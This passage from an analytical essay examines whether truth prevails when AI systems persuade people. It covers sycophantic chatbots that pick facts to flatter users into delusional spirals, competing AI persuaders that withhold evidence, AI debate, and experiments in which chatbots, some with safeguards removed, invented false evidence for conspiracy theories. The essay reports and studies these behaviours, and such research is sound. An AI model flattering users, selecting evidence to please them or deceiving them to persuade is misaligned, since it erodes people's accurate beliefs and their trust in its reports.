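A person can also keep receiving evidence but stop giving it any weight. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) models scientists who trust colleagues less the more they disagree with them. Its motivating example is chronic Lyme disease. Doctors disagree about whether the infection persists after a short course of antibiotics. Both sides see similar patients and read the same articles, but each discounts the other's evidence.

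This model is the propagandist model without the propagandist or the policy makers. The scientists don't know whether the new treatment is slightly better or slightly worse than the familiar one, and they all see each other's results. How much a scientist trusts a colleague's result depends on d, the gap between their probabilities that the new treatment is better, and m, how quickly trust falls with disagreement. The scientist takes the result at full strength if d is zero, gives it less weight as d × m rises, and ignores it once d × m reaches 1.

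Small gaps in belief can then grow. In one example, two scientists start out 60% and 30% confident that a new treatment is better than the familiar one. The first tries it on ten patients and it works for seven. Her confidence rises to 88%, but the other's rises only to 45%, because he half-distrusts her. The gap has widened from 30 points to 43, so he will give her next result even less weight. He also produces no useful evidence himself, because he still prefers the familiar treatment and everyone already knows how often that works.

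Without distrust (m = 0), the group always reaches a consensus, usually on the truth. With distrust, about 40% of simulations across all the settings ended in a true consensus, 10% in a false one and 50% in stable polarization. In the polarized runs, one camp was more than 99% sure of the truth, and the rest held beliefs too far from that camp's to be influenced by its evidence. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these percentages too seriously because they depend on the settings chosen. In a variant where scientists treat a result from a colleague with very different beliefs as evidence for the opposite conclusion, more of them usually ended up wrong.

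Permanent polarization requires some people to ignore others completely. At m = 1, nobody ignores anyone completely and the group always agrees eventually, but agreement takes two or three times as long as it would without distrust. If trust falls steeply without ever reaching zero, it can delay agreement so long that the split is permanent in practice. A follow-up, *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), extends the model to several beliefs to study how opinions on separate questions become correlated.

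The people who most need a truthful AI system's evidence may therefore give it the least weight. But trusting all sources equally would be a mistake, because some do mislead. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest distrusting sources whose results persistently differ from most others'. This is harder than distrusting people one disagrees with, but it doesn't split the community in the same way.

### A chatbot that answers to please

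Chatbots add a more direct kind of feedback through sycophancy, their tendency to agree with and validate whatever opinion the user expresses. Sycophancy arises partly from training on users' ratings, since users often rate agreeable answers highly. Journalists have linked it to "delusional spirals", in which long conversations leave people confident of outlandish beliefs. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe.

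*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to test whether sycophancy could cause such spirals in someone who reasons well. Its example is vaccine safety, but its numbers happen to match the town's, so the model applies directly to the town. Each round of conversation has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion, which she draws at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure of lead, she says "lead" 70% of the time.
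2. The bot privately looks at two items. Each points to lead with a probability of 60% if the pipes leach lead and 40% if they don't.
3. The bot chooses a reply. With probability π it replies sycophantically, picking whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated. Otherwise it reports one of the two items at random.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

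The bot has no aim of its own concerning the water, and it need not know whether there is lead. An inventing bot may misreport an item to please the user. A factual bot can only choose which of the two real items to report, so it is truthful in the narrow sense. A naive user assumes that every reply is impartial. An informed user knows everything about the procedure except the value of π. At first she considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and she learns about π and the pipes together.

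Chandra and colleagues started users at even odds and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π. They counted the conversations in which the user at any point became at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

| Bot | User | How often users became 99% sure of the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing | Naive | Rises with π, from almost never at 0 to half of all conversations at 1 |
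| Factual | Naive | Less often, but still rises with π and is clearly above the impartial bot's rate even at 0.1 |
| Inventing | Informed | Far less often; clearly above the impartial bot's rate from 0.1 to 0.5, and declining from 0.6 |
| Factual | Informed | Less often than for naive users, but clearly above the impartial bot's rate from 0.2 upward |

The half at π = 1 arises because an inventing bot that always flatters gives users no information about the pipes, so they become certain of whichever view they happened to voice early on. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a similar result for a bot that makes up examples to fit the user's hypothesis. The average belief across many users stays where it began, while each user grows more certain.

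To separate the effect of flattery from that of plain inaccuracy, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that invented replies at random. It misled naive users too, but significantly less often than the flattering bot at every π above zero.

The factual bot matters most for the long-run exposure argument because everything it tells the user is true. It still raised the rate of false certainty, so a steady supply of true items did not overwhelm its bias. Among informed users, it even misled more people than the inventing bot did. Chandra and colleagues suggest that flattery is harder to detect when it consists only of selected facts.

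The phrase "ideal Bayesians" in the paper's title describes the informed user better than the naive one. The naive user applies Bayes' rule correctly, but she has ruled out sycophancy in advance, so her model is misspecified in the same way as the model of the niece who ignores her uncle's silences.

### After the hundredth round

Chandra and colleagues simulated conversations of no more than a hundred rounds, which is short for an argument about the long run. But the rules of their model determine what would happen in longer conversations.

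Suppose a naive user has become almost certain that the water is safe, and says so in nearly every round. An impartial reply from the factual bot points to lead 60% of the time. A sycophantic reply points to lead only if both items do, so that the bot has nothing else to report, and the probability of that is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The overall probability that a reply points to lead is therefore

0.6 × (1 − π) + 0.36 × π = 0.6 − 0.24π

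If this is above 0.5, the replies pull her back toward the truth on average, however certain she has become. If it is below 0.5, which happens when π exceeds 5/12 (about 42%), they push her further away, and some naive users never learn the truth. Every naive user eventually learns it when π is 5/12 or less.

The table gives the results for users who start at even odds. They are calculated from the model's rules and do not appear in the paper.

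| Sycophancy rate π | Replies pointing to lead, for a user almost sure there is none | Users who end up permanently certain of the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | none |
| 0.4 | 50.4% | none |
| 0.5 | 48% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 45.6% | 7% |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 9% |
| 1 | 36% | 15% |

85% of these users learn the truth even with a bot that flatters at every opportunity, because a factual bot helps anyone who already leans the right way. Users who begin on the wrong side do much worse. When π is 0.6, only about one in five of those who start at 1% on lead ever learn the truth. With an impartial bot, all of them would learn it, after about 113 items on average.

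Even below the threshold, recovery can be slow. When π is 0.4, a user who is almost certain of the falsehood initially recovers at only one twenty-fifth of the speed she would with an impartial bot.

The 5/12 threshold also depends on the bot having just two items to choose from. With three it falls to 26%, and with ten to 17%. As the number of items grows, it approaches one-sixth, the threshold for the inventing bot. A chatbot that can search the web has far more than two facts available, so forbidding it to invent things may do little to protect a naive user. Better evidence helps more, because a factual bot choosing between two items could not sustain false certainty at any π if each item were right more than about 71% of the time.

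The evidence is mixed on whether real chatbots are above the threshold. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues as putting π at 50% to 70% for leading models, which would be above 5/12. But Batista and Griffiths report that the models in that study behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases, and that in only 14.7% did they abandon a correct answer for an incorrect one after the user disagreed. If the second figure is the right one to compare, the models were well below 5/12, and slightly below even one-sixth. Batista and Griffiths also describe a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues that suggests models are above 5/12. When a user simply stated an incorrect belief, models from seven families agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average.

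The tests recorded whether a model gave in to a user's opinion, so none of these figures measures π, which is how often a bot chooses its evidence to please the user. Chatbots have also changed a good deal since 2025. The estimates make it plausible, but can't establish, that some chatbots have been above the threshold for some questions.

Evidence from other sources can correct a naive user's beliefs. At a π of 0.6, one unselected item for every two replies from the bot is enough to turn the average back toward the truth. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which belief changes continuously. There too, false conviction sustains itself once the combined strength of the bot's echoing and the user's taste for flattery passes a threshold, and strong outside evidence can reverse it. The paper also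 finds that a bot that picks only supportive facts is harder to counter than one that makes things up. The model's quantities don't correspond to anything that has been measured, so the agreement supports the existence of a threshold but doesn't show where it lies.

### Users who know about the flattery

A general theorem limits the risk that the bot will mislead an informed user. Let R be the probability of all the replies so far if the water is safe, divided by their probability if it contains lead. If the water does contain lead, and the user's account of how the bot works is correct, then R is a martingale that starts at 1. By Ville's inequality (Jean Ville, 1939), the chance that R ever reaches a level c is at most 1/c. A user who starts at even odds becomes 99% certain that the water is safe only if R reaches 99. The chance of that is at most 1 in 99, or about 1%, however long the conversation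 lasts and however cleverly the bot selects what to say.

With an impartial bot, the actual chance is about 0.8%. For an informed user who is unsure of π, the 1% limit applies to the chance averaged over her prior on π, so the chance can exceed 1% for some values of π if it is lower for others.

This fits the simulations, in which informed users rarely became certain of the falsehood at any π. The increases that Chandra and colleagues found are real but must be small on average. With 10,000 conversations per setting, even a rise from 0.3% to 0.5% would be statistically significant. They reply that a small rate can still harm many people when a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users. That is true, but it is a separate concern from whether truth wins in the long run.

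Informed users also recover. As long as such a user gives both answers some probability, she will sometimes voice each opinion. If there is lead, the factual bot's replies point to lead 60% − 24%π of the time when she says "safe" and 60% + 24%π of the time when she says "lead", so the two rates add up to 120%. If there is no lead, they add up to 80%. Neither sum depends on π, so she can work out the answer by adding the two rates, and she learns the truth with probability one.

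A naive user can get much the same benefit by voicing each opinion half the time, whatever she really thinks. The flattery then cancels out, and 60% of the replies point to lead, as with an impartial bot. Ghosh and colleagues propose a related test for a user who is still unsure. She starts several separate conversations, leans slightly one way or the other in each, and sees whether the bot gives conflicting evidence. Both methods assume that the bot responds only to what the user has just said, so they may fail if it remembers earlier conversations that reveal her real opinion.

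It is doubtful that many real people resemble the informed user. A person can know that chatbots flatter without knowing exactly how they choose what to mention. Chandra and colleagues note that Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling. In several studies they cite, some people who noticed the flattery became more sceptical, while others accepted it or even liked it.

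### Evidence from real conversations

Batista and Griffiths tested the effect of selected examples on 557 people. Each participant saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, the participant stated a guess and a confidence level, and a chatbot running GPT-5.1 offered another sequence. When the chatbot presented random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 5.9% when it had no special instructions about which sequences to show.

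Confidence moved the opposite way, rising by about 5 points on a 100-point scale with the ordinary chatbot and falling by 57 points with the random sequences, which kept contradicting people's narrower guesses. The ordinary chatbot had not been told to flatter, but people did about as badly with it as with a version instructed to confirm their guesses, where 8.4% found the rule. The task was abstract and took about five minutes, and 16% of the random-sequence group never gave a final confidence rating. The study provides good evidence that true examples can mislead when they fit the user's guess, but little evidence about beliefs that people have held for years.

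The best source on longer conversations is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. An AI model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed at least one sign of sycophancy. In 37.5%, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and it sometimes dismissed evidence against them. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long, on average, as it did after other messages.

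Heavy flattery and delusion occur together in the real spirals in these logs, as the models assume, but we can't tell from the logs whether the flattery caused the delusions. A user who is already deluded may draw out more agreement, and a person absorbed in a conversation may both prolong it and express affection. The participants volunteered because they had been harmed, and Moore and colleagues left out logs without signs of delusion, so there is no group of ordinary users for comparison. The 70% figure is not an estimate of π, because it counts things like summarising the user's words approvingly, which need not involve selecting evidence. Most of the messages came from conversations with GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

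Newer models may still have the problem. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and a Qwen model on simulated users with delusional beliefs. The models criticised the claims correctly in isolation. In conversation, they pushed back somewhat when instructed to be honest, but drifted back to agreement within a few turns. The samples were small, and most of the tests used only one model. Luthra suggests, but did not test, that a model follows the pattern of its own earlier replies. If so, π would rise during a conversation, and a chatbot that starts below the threshold could end up above it.

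## Check whether competition between AI persuaders forces the truth out

A flattering chatbot can keep a user in error partly because nobody else in the conversation gains by correcting the mistake. Competition could supply a critic. If one AI system benefits from a false belief and another benefits from exposing it, the second has an incentive to reveal what the first left out. This is the strongest theoretical case that truth wins, and it doesn't depend on the long run, because a single debate can be enough.

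### When silence gives the answer away

Sometimes a persuader has to reveal the truth even without a rival. Economists call this unraveling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, and Sanford Grossman, in a paper published the same year, explained why it happens.

Suppose a water company holds a certificate that grades its water from 1 to 5, where 5 is best and every grade is equally likely. The company can publish the certificate or keep quiet, but it can't forge one, and residents know that it has one. If companies of every grade kept quiet, residents would assume an average grade of 3, so a company with a 4 or a 5 would do better to publish. Residents would then take silence to mean a grade of 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so a company with a 3 would publish too. That would lower the average for silent companies to 1.5, so a company with a 2 would also publish. Only a company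 with a 1 would have no reason to publish, so residents could work out its grade from its silence.

The reasoning fails if a company might be silent because it has nothing to publish, a case that Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. If the company has a certificate only half the time, residents should treat silence as a grade of about 2.6, so a company with a 1 or a 2 does better by staying silent. The reasoning also requires residents to be suspicious enough of silence, and many receivers in Jin and colleagues' disclosure game were not.

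### What a rival adds

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when competition between parties can replace a judge's scepticism. A judge who knows what the parties want and what they could reveal can draw the sceptical inference unaided, so may not need competition. Competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated judge, but it is enough if the parties' interests are so opposed that, whenever the judge is about to decide wrongly, one of them prefers the right decision and can produce the evidence for it.

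The town example shows both halves of this result. Suppose there are ten items of evidence about the pipes, six pointing to lead and four to safe water. A water company's AI and a pipe maker's AI can each find all ten, but each shows listeners only the items that help its owner. Listeners start at even odds, and every item has its usual strength.

| Listener | Hears | Probability of lead |
|---|---|---|
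| Takes items at face value | Water company's AI only | 16% |
| Takes items at face value | Pipe maker's AI only | 92% |
| Takes items at face value | Both | 69% |
| Knows that ten items exist | Either or both | 69% |

The listener who knows that ten items exist can work out what the missing ones show, by the same unraveling as before. The listener who takes items at face value is badly misled if she hears either system alone, but after hearing both she reaches exactly the probability that all ten items justify. Her selection neglect does no harm because the two systems together present all ten items. With 57 items on file, hearing both systems would on average take her to 99%, without the year she would have to wait if the items arrived one a week.

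Competition can force the truth out only if both systems can show all their evidence. If each may show only three items, a listener who hears both stays at 50%, like the reader of the reporter's balanced pairs.

Repetition, which AI makes easy, can also spoil the result. If the water company's AI posts each of its four items three times under different names, a listener who counts every post as a separate item ends up at 8%.

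### When competition hides evidence

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) models persuaders who choose what evidence to produce. The persuaders share a prior and choose their tests at the same time, the tests cost nothing, and everyone sees the results. The model also assumes that no persuader can drown out the others with useless messages.

In this model, competing persuaders never reveal less than a cartel would, whatever the persuaders want, if and only if the situation is "Blackwell-connected". This means that each persuader, whatever the others do, can alone raise the public's information to any higher level that the whole group could reach. The term refers to David Blackwell's ranking of experiments by how informative they are.

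To prove this, suppose a cartel would reveal more than the competitors do. The cartel's choice gives its members the highest total payoff, so at least one of them prefers it to the competitive outcome. That member can bring it about alone, so the competitive outcome isn't stable. If the persuaders can also run the same tests and their interests are strictly opposed, every stable outcome reveals as much as possible.

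Without the condition, competition can leave the truth hidden, as in Gentzkow and Kamenica's example of two drug companies. Each company's drug has a 20% chance of working well for any given consumer, and each company can reveal only whether its own drug works well. Half of consumers always buy the drug that looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug will probably work well. If both companies stay quiet, each sells to 25% of consumers. If both reveal, each sells to 34%. But a company that reveals alone sells to 20% while its rival sells to 40%, so both stay quiet. If each could test the other's drug too, full disclosure would be stable.

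AI developers may be in the same position with their own systems' error rates when outsiders can't test those systems. In the town, the condition fails if only the water company can sample the water in its pipes.

Speed can create a similar trap. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, two news outlets can each publish immediately from public information or take time to check. Checking takes weak reporters longer, so an outlet that checks reveals how good its reporters are, and most are weak. Unless the outlets care enough about accuracy, both rush, even if both would be better off checking.

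The result also depends on the persuaders moving at the same time. When they take turns, one may withhold evidence it would like people to see because it expects a rival to respond with evidence that leaves it worse off.

### When no system shares the user's interests

Real AI companies are rarely strict opponents. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a user can do well when every available system has somewhat different goals from hers. In its motivating example, a doctor's AI advisers all prefer good treatments but also favour their own sponsors' drugs. If every drug company sponsors an adviser, these biases cancel out when averaged.

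In the model, each developer commits to a rule for how its AI will converse, much as a company does when it releases a fixed version of its AI. The user knows these rules, talks to all the AIs, and takes the action that looks best given what she has learned. The outcome is an equilibrium if no developer could gain by changing only its own rule.

The main condition is that some weighted mix of the systems' payoffs comes close to the user's payoff. For every action she might take and every state of the world,

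|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + w_kU_k + c − u| ≤ ε

Here u is the user's payoff and U₁ to U_k are the systems' payoffs, all between 0 and 1. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, c is any constant, and ε measures the misfit. If any one of the systems could tell the user her best action, in every equilibrium she does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned AI, even if she doesn't know the weights.

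Collina and colleagues give a small example with a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The table applies their numbers to the town's vote, with a two-thirds prior probability of lead. The payoffs go up to 2, but their scale doesn't matter.

| Decision and truth | Resident | Pipe maker's AI | Water company's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace, and there is lead | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Replace, and there is no lead | 1 | 1 | 0 |
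| Keep, and there is lead | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Keep, and there is no lead | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Each system always wants the same decision, but the resident's payoff is the sum of theirs in every row, so the misfit is zero.

Suppose each system ignores the other. Residents already lean toward replacement, so the pipe maker's AI reveals nothing. The water company's AI reports "safe" whenever the pipes are safe, and also half the time when they leach lead. After such a report, the pipes are equally likely to be safe or to leach lead, and a resident who breaks ties in favour of the old pipes votes to keep them. Her average payoff is 5/3, the same as if she ignored both systems and voted to replace the pipes.

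Now suppose the systems respond to each other. The pipe maker's AI was earning an average of 2/3 and would earn 4/3 by always revealing the truth, so it switches to doing that. The water company's AI can't hide anything after that, and the resident's average payoff rises to 2, the highest possible. No outcome that is worse for her is stable, because full disclosure gives the two systems a combined payoff of 2. If she gets less than 2, their combined payoff is also less than 2, so at least one of them would gain by disclosing everything. The general proof is the same argument with an error of up to ε on each side.

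The guarantee weakens quickly as the misfit grows. If a resident scores 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one, she averages 2/3 by always voting to replace. Once ε exceeds 1/6, the theorem guarantees her less than that.

It also assumes a user who interprets every message perfectly. Collina and colleagues relax this assumption in a second theorem, where the user reports her current estimates and chooses somewhat randomly among good actions. But its bounds are very loose. For a user with two options, they require about 120 trillion rounds of conversation to guarantee a 95% chance that she can estimate each option's value to within 0.1. Real conversations might need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't show that they would.

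The experiments in the paper mainly test whether a mix of systems can match a user better than any single system does. In one, a language model's scores for 1,000 moral scenarios represented the user's values, and 100 rewordings of its instructions represented 100 imperfect systems. The best mix had about 52% less squared error than the best single system. In another, average human film ratings represented the user's values, and the reduction was more than 70%. Mixes of survey answers from nine language models also matched individual Americans better than any single model did.

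These results make the condition more plausible, but they measure average error, while the theorem limits worst-case error. Rewordings of one prompt also poorly represent companies with different commercial interests. Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for markets of up to six systems. The user always did at least as well as the theory guarantees, and in most cases adding a second system helped her significantly.

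The condition is also likely to hold if every developer tries to build a system that serves the user's interests and the developers' errors are independent. According to the paper's formula, with two actions and two states, 254 systems are enough for a 95% chance that the misfit is at most 0.1. Fewer might be enough, but only a handful of companies make leading models, and models trained on similar data probably share many errors.

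### When checking costs more than asserting

The pipe maker's AI can win by revealing the truth only if residents can tell that it has. If two opposed persuaders can lie without penalty and nobody can check their claims, they convey nothing, because each would make the same claims whatever the facts were. Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Costly Talk*, studied an intermediate case, where two fully informed opponents can lie but bigger lies take more effort or do more damage to their reputations.

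Some equilibria in Vaccari's model still reveal everything the listener needs, but they depend on the listener holding strange beliefs. In one of them, if both persuaders unexpectedly report the same true figure, the listener has to suspect that both have departed from their usual behaviour and that one is acting against its own interest. Vaccari rules out such beliefs, which leaves essentially one equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the persuaders tell the truth when the facts are clear-cut. Otherwise they sometimes exaggerate, and the listener sometimes decides wrongly.

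The cost of lying determines which facts count as clear-cut. Suppose two sides dispute whether the lead level exceeds a legal limit. Winning is worth 100 to each side, and a lie costs 10 for every unit it is off, so neither side will misstate the level by more than 10 units. If the sides are otherwise evenly matched, the listener follows whichever report is further from the limit, so a liar has to misstate the level by twice its true distance from the limit. Lying therefore can't be worthwhile if the level is more than 5 units from the limit. If AI cuts the cost of a convincing lie to 1 per unit, that margin grows to 50 units, and lying becomes worthwhile in many more disputes.

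Truthful AI could restore full disclosure in this model, which has a fully revealing equilibrium if one persuader cannot misreport. But the listener has to know that this persuader cannot misreport. The resident didn't know this about her fact-checker, because she suspected that it was captured.

Competition can also favor the truth if people can check claims. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, in the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Whether it is harder depends partly on how many claims the judge has to examine. If a persuader makes 20 claims, 5 of them false, a resident who checks 3 at random has a 60% chance of catching a lie. If the persuader hides the same 5 among 100 claims, her chance falls to 14%. A rival can solve this problem by pointing her to a false claim, as long as she can quickly confirm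 that it is false.

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested the effect of checking in a game between language models. A sender knew 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and tried to make the case look good. Half of these facts could be checked, but the receiver had only two to eight checks. The sender lost its whole reward for persuasion if a fully reliable check contradicted one of its claims.

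To isolate the effect of checking, Mahmud and colleagues reran the game with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. When the receiver could check nothing and Grok could make claims without penalty, Grok invented and exaggerated much more. When the receiver automatically saw the true value of every fact Grok mentioned, Grok mostly stopped inventing facts and instead left out unfavourable ones. The receiver's estimates became more accurate as verification went from none to partial to full.

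This result fits the theory, but it comes from one pair of models that newer ones have since surpassed. The receivers were AI models, not people, and each faced only one sender. The study is therefore evidence about verification, but it doesn't show how much a competing sender would help.

The wider tournament, with five models in each role, gives mixed evidence on whether lying helps. GPT-4.1-mini made almost no false claims as a sender and averaged 0.46, while the two best senders made many and averaged 0.52. But Gemini 3 Flash also made false claims and averaged only 0.45. Kimi K2 Thinking did best in the 12-fact games by inventing and exaggerating freely, but lost its lead in the 24-fact games, where receivers caught it more often.

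Receivers can also learn to check more efficiently. In the 24-fact games, guidance based on what the most successful receivers had checked cut Grok's checking costs by about 19% and raised its score as a receiver by 6.5%.

### Missing rivals and separate audiences

Competition can't help if none of the persuaders gains from the truth. If no pipe maker operates in the town, listeners who take the water company's items at face value stay at 16%. A truthful AI system could take the pipe maker's place, but besides never lying, it would have to look for what the company left out and show it to the people who had heard the company's side.

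Several competitors don't help either if they all gain from the same falsehood. Suppose the water company and the mayor each run an AI system, and both want to keep the old pipes whether or not they leach lead. No mix of their interests favours replacement. For a resident who scores 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one, the misfit is 1/2, and the theorem gives her no guarantee. Adding ten more systems with the same aim would not change the misfit.

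AI companies could share this kind of interest in flattering users. Collina and colleagues' third theorem gives the same 2ε guarantee to a user who evaluates all the systems and then picks one, but only if she picks the one that actually serves her best. If users instead pick the one they find most agreeable, competition rewards flattery, because a company that flatters less loses customers to the others.

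Truly opposed systems can also fail to bring out the truth if each has its own audience. In the ten-item example, residents who hear only the water company's AI end up at 16% and those who hear only the pipe maker's AI end up at 92%, even though every item is accurate and the contest is perfectly balanced.

Making a second opinion easier to get can backfire. Thordal-Le Quement modelled a listener who consults experts one at a time, pays for each consultation and can't tell which experts are biased. A biased expert may imitate an unbiased one to stop her from consulting others, which makes each expert's advice less informative. The listener can end up worse off with more experts, more trustworthy experts or cheaper consultations. The model assumes that the experts' claims can't be verified. The risk is smaller for a resident who can check what she hears, but she still has to seek a second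 opinion.

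## Measure whether true claims persuade better than false ones

Whether a resident who hears both sides ends up nearer the truth depends on how far each side moves her and how often she hears it. Suppose a share p of her conversations with AI systems argue for the truth about the pipes. If each of these raises her log-odds on the truth by a, and each misleading conversation lowers them by b, her average gain per conversation is

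p × a − (1 − p) × b

Truth has an advantage if a is larger than b. If a and b are equal, the gain is (2p − 1) × a, and truth wins only if most conversations argue for it.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test has the same persuader argue for true and false claims, with equal effort, to randomly assigned people. Equal effort is hard to guarantee with AI because developers train models to be accurate, so a model may argue with less effort for a claim it would normally reject.

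Listeners' prior knowledge can also distort the comparison. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-option questions and paid them for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. The rest chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, or a human who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

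People chose Claude's answer 89% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. Much of that gap would exist without Claude, because people who took the quiz alone chose the right answer 70% of the time. Compared with them, a truthful Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points and a deceptive Claude lowered it by 15.1.

Accuracy had more room to fall than to rise, which makes the deceiver seem more effective here. Log-odds allow for this. On that scale, Claude raised the group's accuracy by 0.69 and lowered it by 0.65, so it was about equally effective in both directions. DeepSeek v3, tested in a second study, raised accuracy by 0.51 and lowered it by 0.80. The paper does not include these conversions, which treat a group's average as if it were one person's belief. But they show that the choice of scale can easily create or remove a truth advantage.

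### Conspiracy theories argued both ways

Costello and colleagues studied people who had not made up their minds, so belief could move about as far in either direction. The 3,996 participants in their four studies each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. A chatbot was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. In every study but the third, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence for either side. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

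The table gives the average change in belief, in points. The first three rows are from Studies 1 to 3, and the rest are from Study 4.

| Model | Fall when it argued against the theory | Rise when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 11.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 |
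| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

In Study 1, the difference between the two directions was not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval includes an average truth advantage of at most about one point. With the models in Study 4, the false side did better in two out of three cases.

The averages don't show how differently belief changed in the two groups. In Study 1, belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory, but in only 7% of those who heard the case for it. Misleading conversations tended to convince many people that a theory might contain some truth, while truthful ones convinced a smaller number to give it up almost entirely.

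Participants could not easily tell that a chatbot was misleading them. In Study 1, they rated the arguments for a theory as stronger than the arguments against it (4.1 versus 3.8 on a five-point scale) and said they had learned more from the arguments in favor. Their trust in AI also rose more after a misleading conversation.

Correction worked well. After the misleading conversations in Study 1, the researchers told participants that the chatbot might have used false information, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. In Study 4, people who had heard the case against a theory also had a correcting conversation, and they kept their new beliefs. This is one of the better signs for truth in these experiments, because correction reversed the effect of false persuasion but not of true persuasion.

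But the correcting chatbot had advantages that a truthful AI system would rarely have in the town. It spoke to people without delay, they already knew they might have been misled, and it had a transcript of everything the first chatbot had told them. A correction of 19.2 points would also undo only one misleading conversation of 13.6 points, not two.

### What an instruction to be accurate changes

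In Study 3, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It remained about as good at reducing belief in a conspiracy theory, but the increase in belief it could produce fell by more than half, to 4.6 points. The share of its supporting claims that were clearly false fell from 23% to 6%. They did not preregister this study separately, so they treat its results as exploratory.

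The instruction reduced the model's persuasive effect in two ways. In 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't. It often began by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points on average in these conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as without the instruction. These figures suggest that a little over half of the total reduction came from weaker arguments and the rest from the model changing sides, though this is a rough calculation that the paper does not make.

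For a fairer comparison, the researchers also looked only at conversations in which the model did or would have argued for the theory. In those conversations, the truthful side was ahead by 3.1 points, which is barely statistically significant. So accuracy does seem to make a misleading persuader less effective, though the model could still raise belief by sharing information selectively.

GPT-5.2, the fourth model in Study 4, was much more resistant. When the researchers instructed it to promote a theory without telling it to be accurate, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%, and belief fell by 14 points. The other three models usually complied. Fact-checks rated 41% of Claude's supporting claims false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's, yet Claude raised belief the most.

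Newer models have since replaced all four, and their behaviour may differ. But the GPT-5.2 result shows that a developer can build a capable model that mostly won't promote conspiracy theories. This truth advantage comes from the persuader, not the listener, so it disappears if the person who wants to mislead the town picks another model.

### Facts and things that look like facts

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tests why these conversations change minds by removing possible causes one at a time. Participants believed a conspiracy theory fairly firmly, at about 81 on a 100-point scale, and the chatbot always argued against it. The chatbot reduced belief by 10.9 points with its usual instructions, but by only 3.8 when the researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoning.

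The other changes the researchers tested in that study made no detectable difference. They told people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, told the AI to inform people instead of persuading them, and roughly halved the length of its replies. In a second study, a single message written for the participant had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. The first study could not detect differences smaller than six or seven points, so some of these changes may have small effects. The results in *Just the Facts* still make it hard to argue that the chatbot succeeded mainly through charm, or because people thought it was neutral.

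Persuasion seems to come mostly from evidence, but listeners can't check it during a conversation, so false claims may work as well as true ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) counted the checkable claims that human and AI persuaders made. AI made about 37 per conversation, and when the researchers restricted its output, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the human experts. Across the conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Persuaders who make more claims usually make more accurate ones too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of accuracy. But if listeners had discounted the false claims, the number of accurate claims should have predicted persuasion better than the total.

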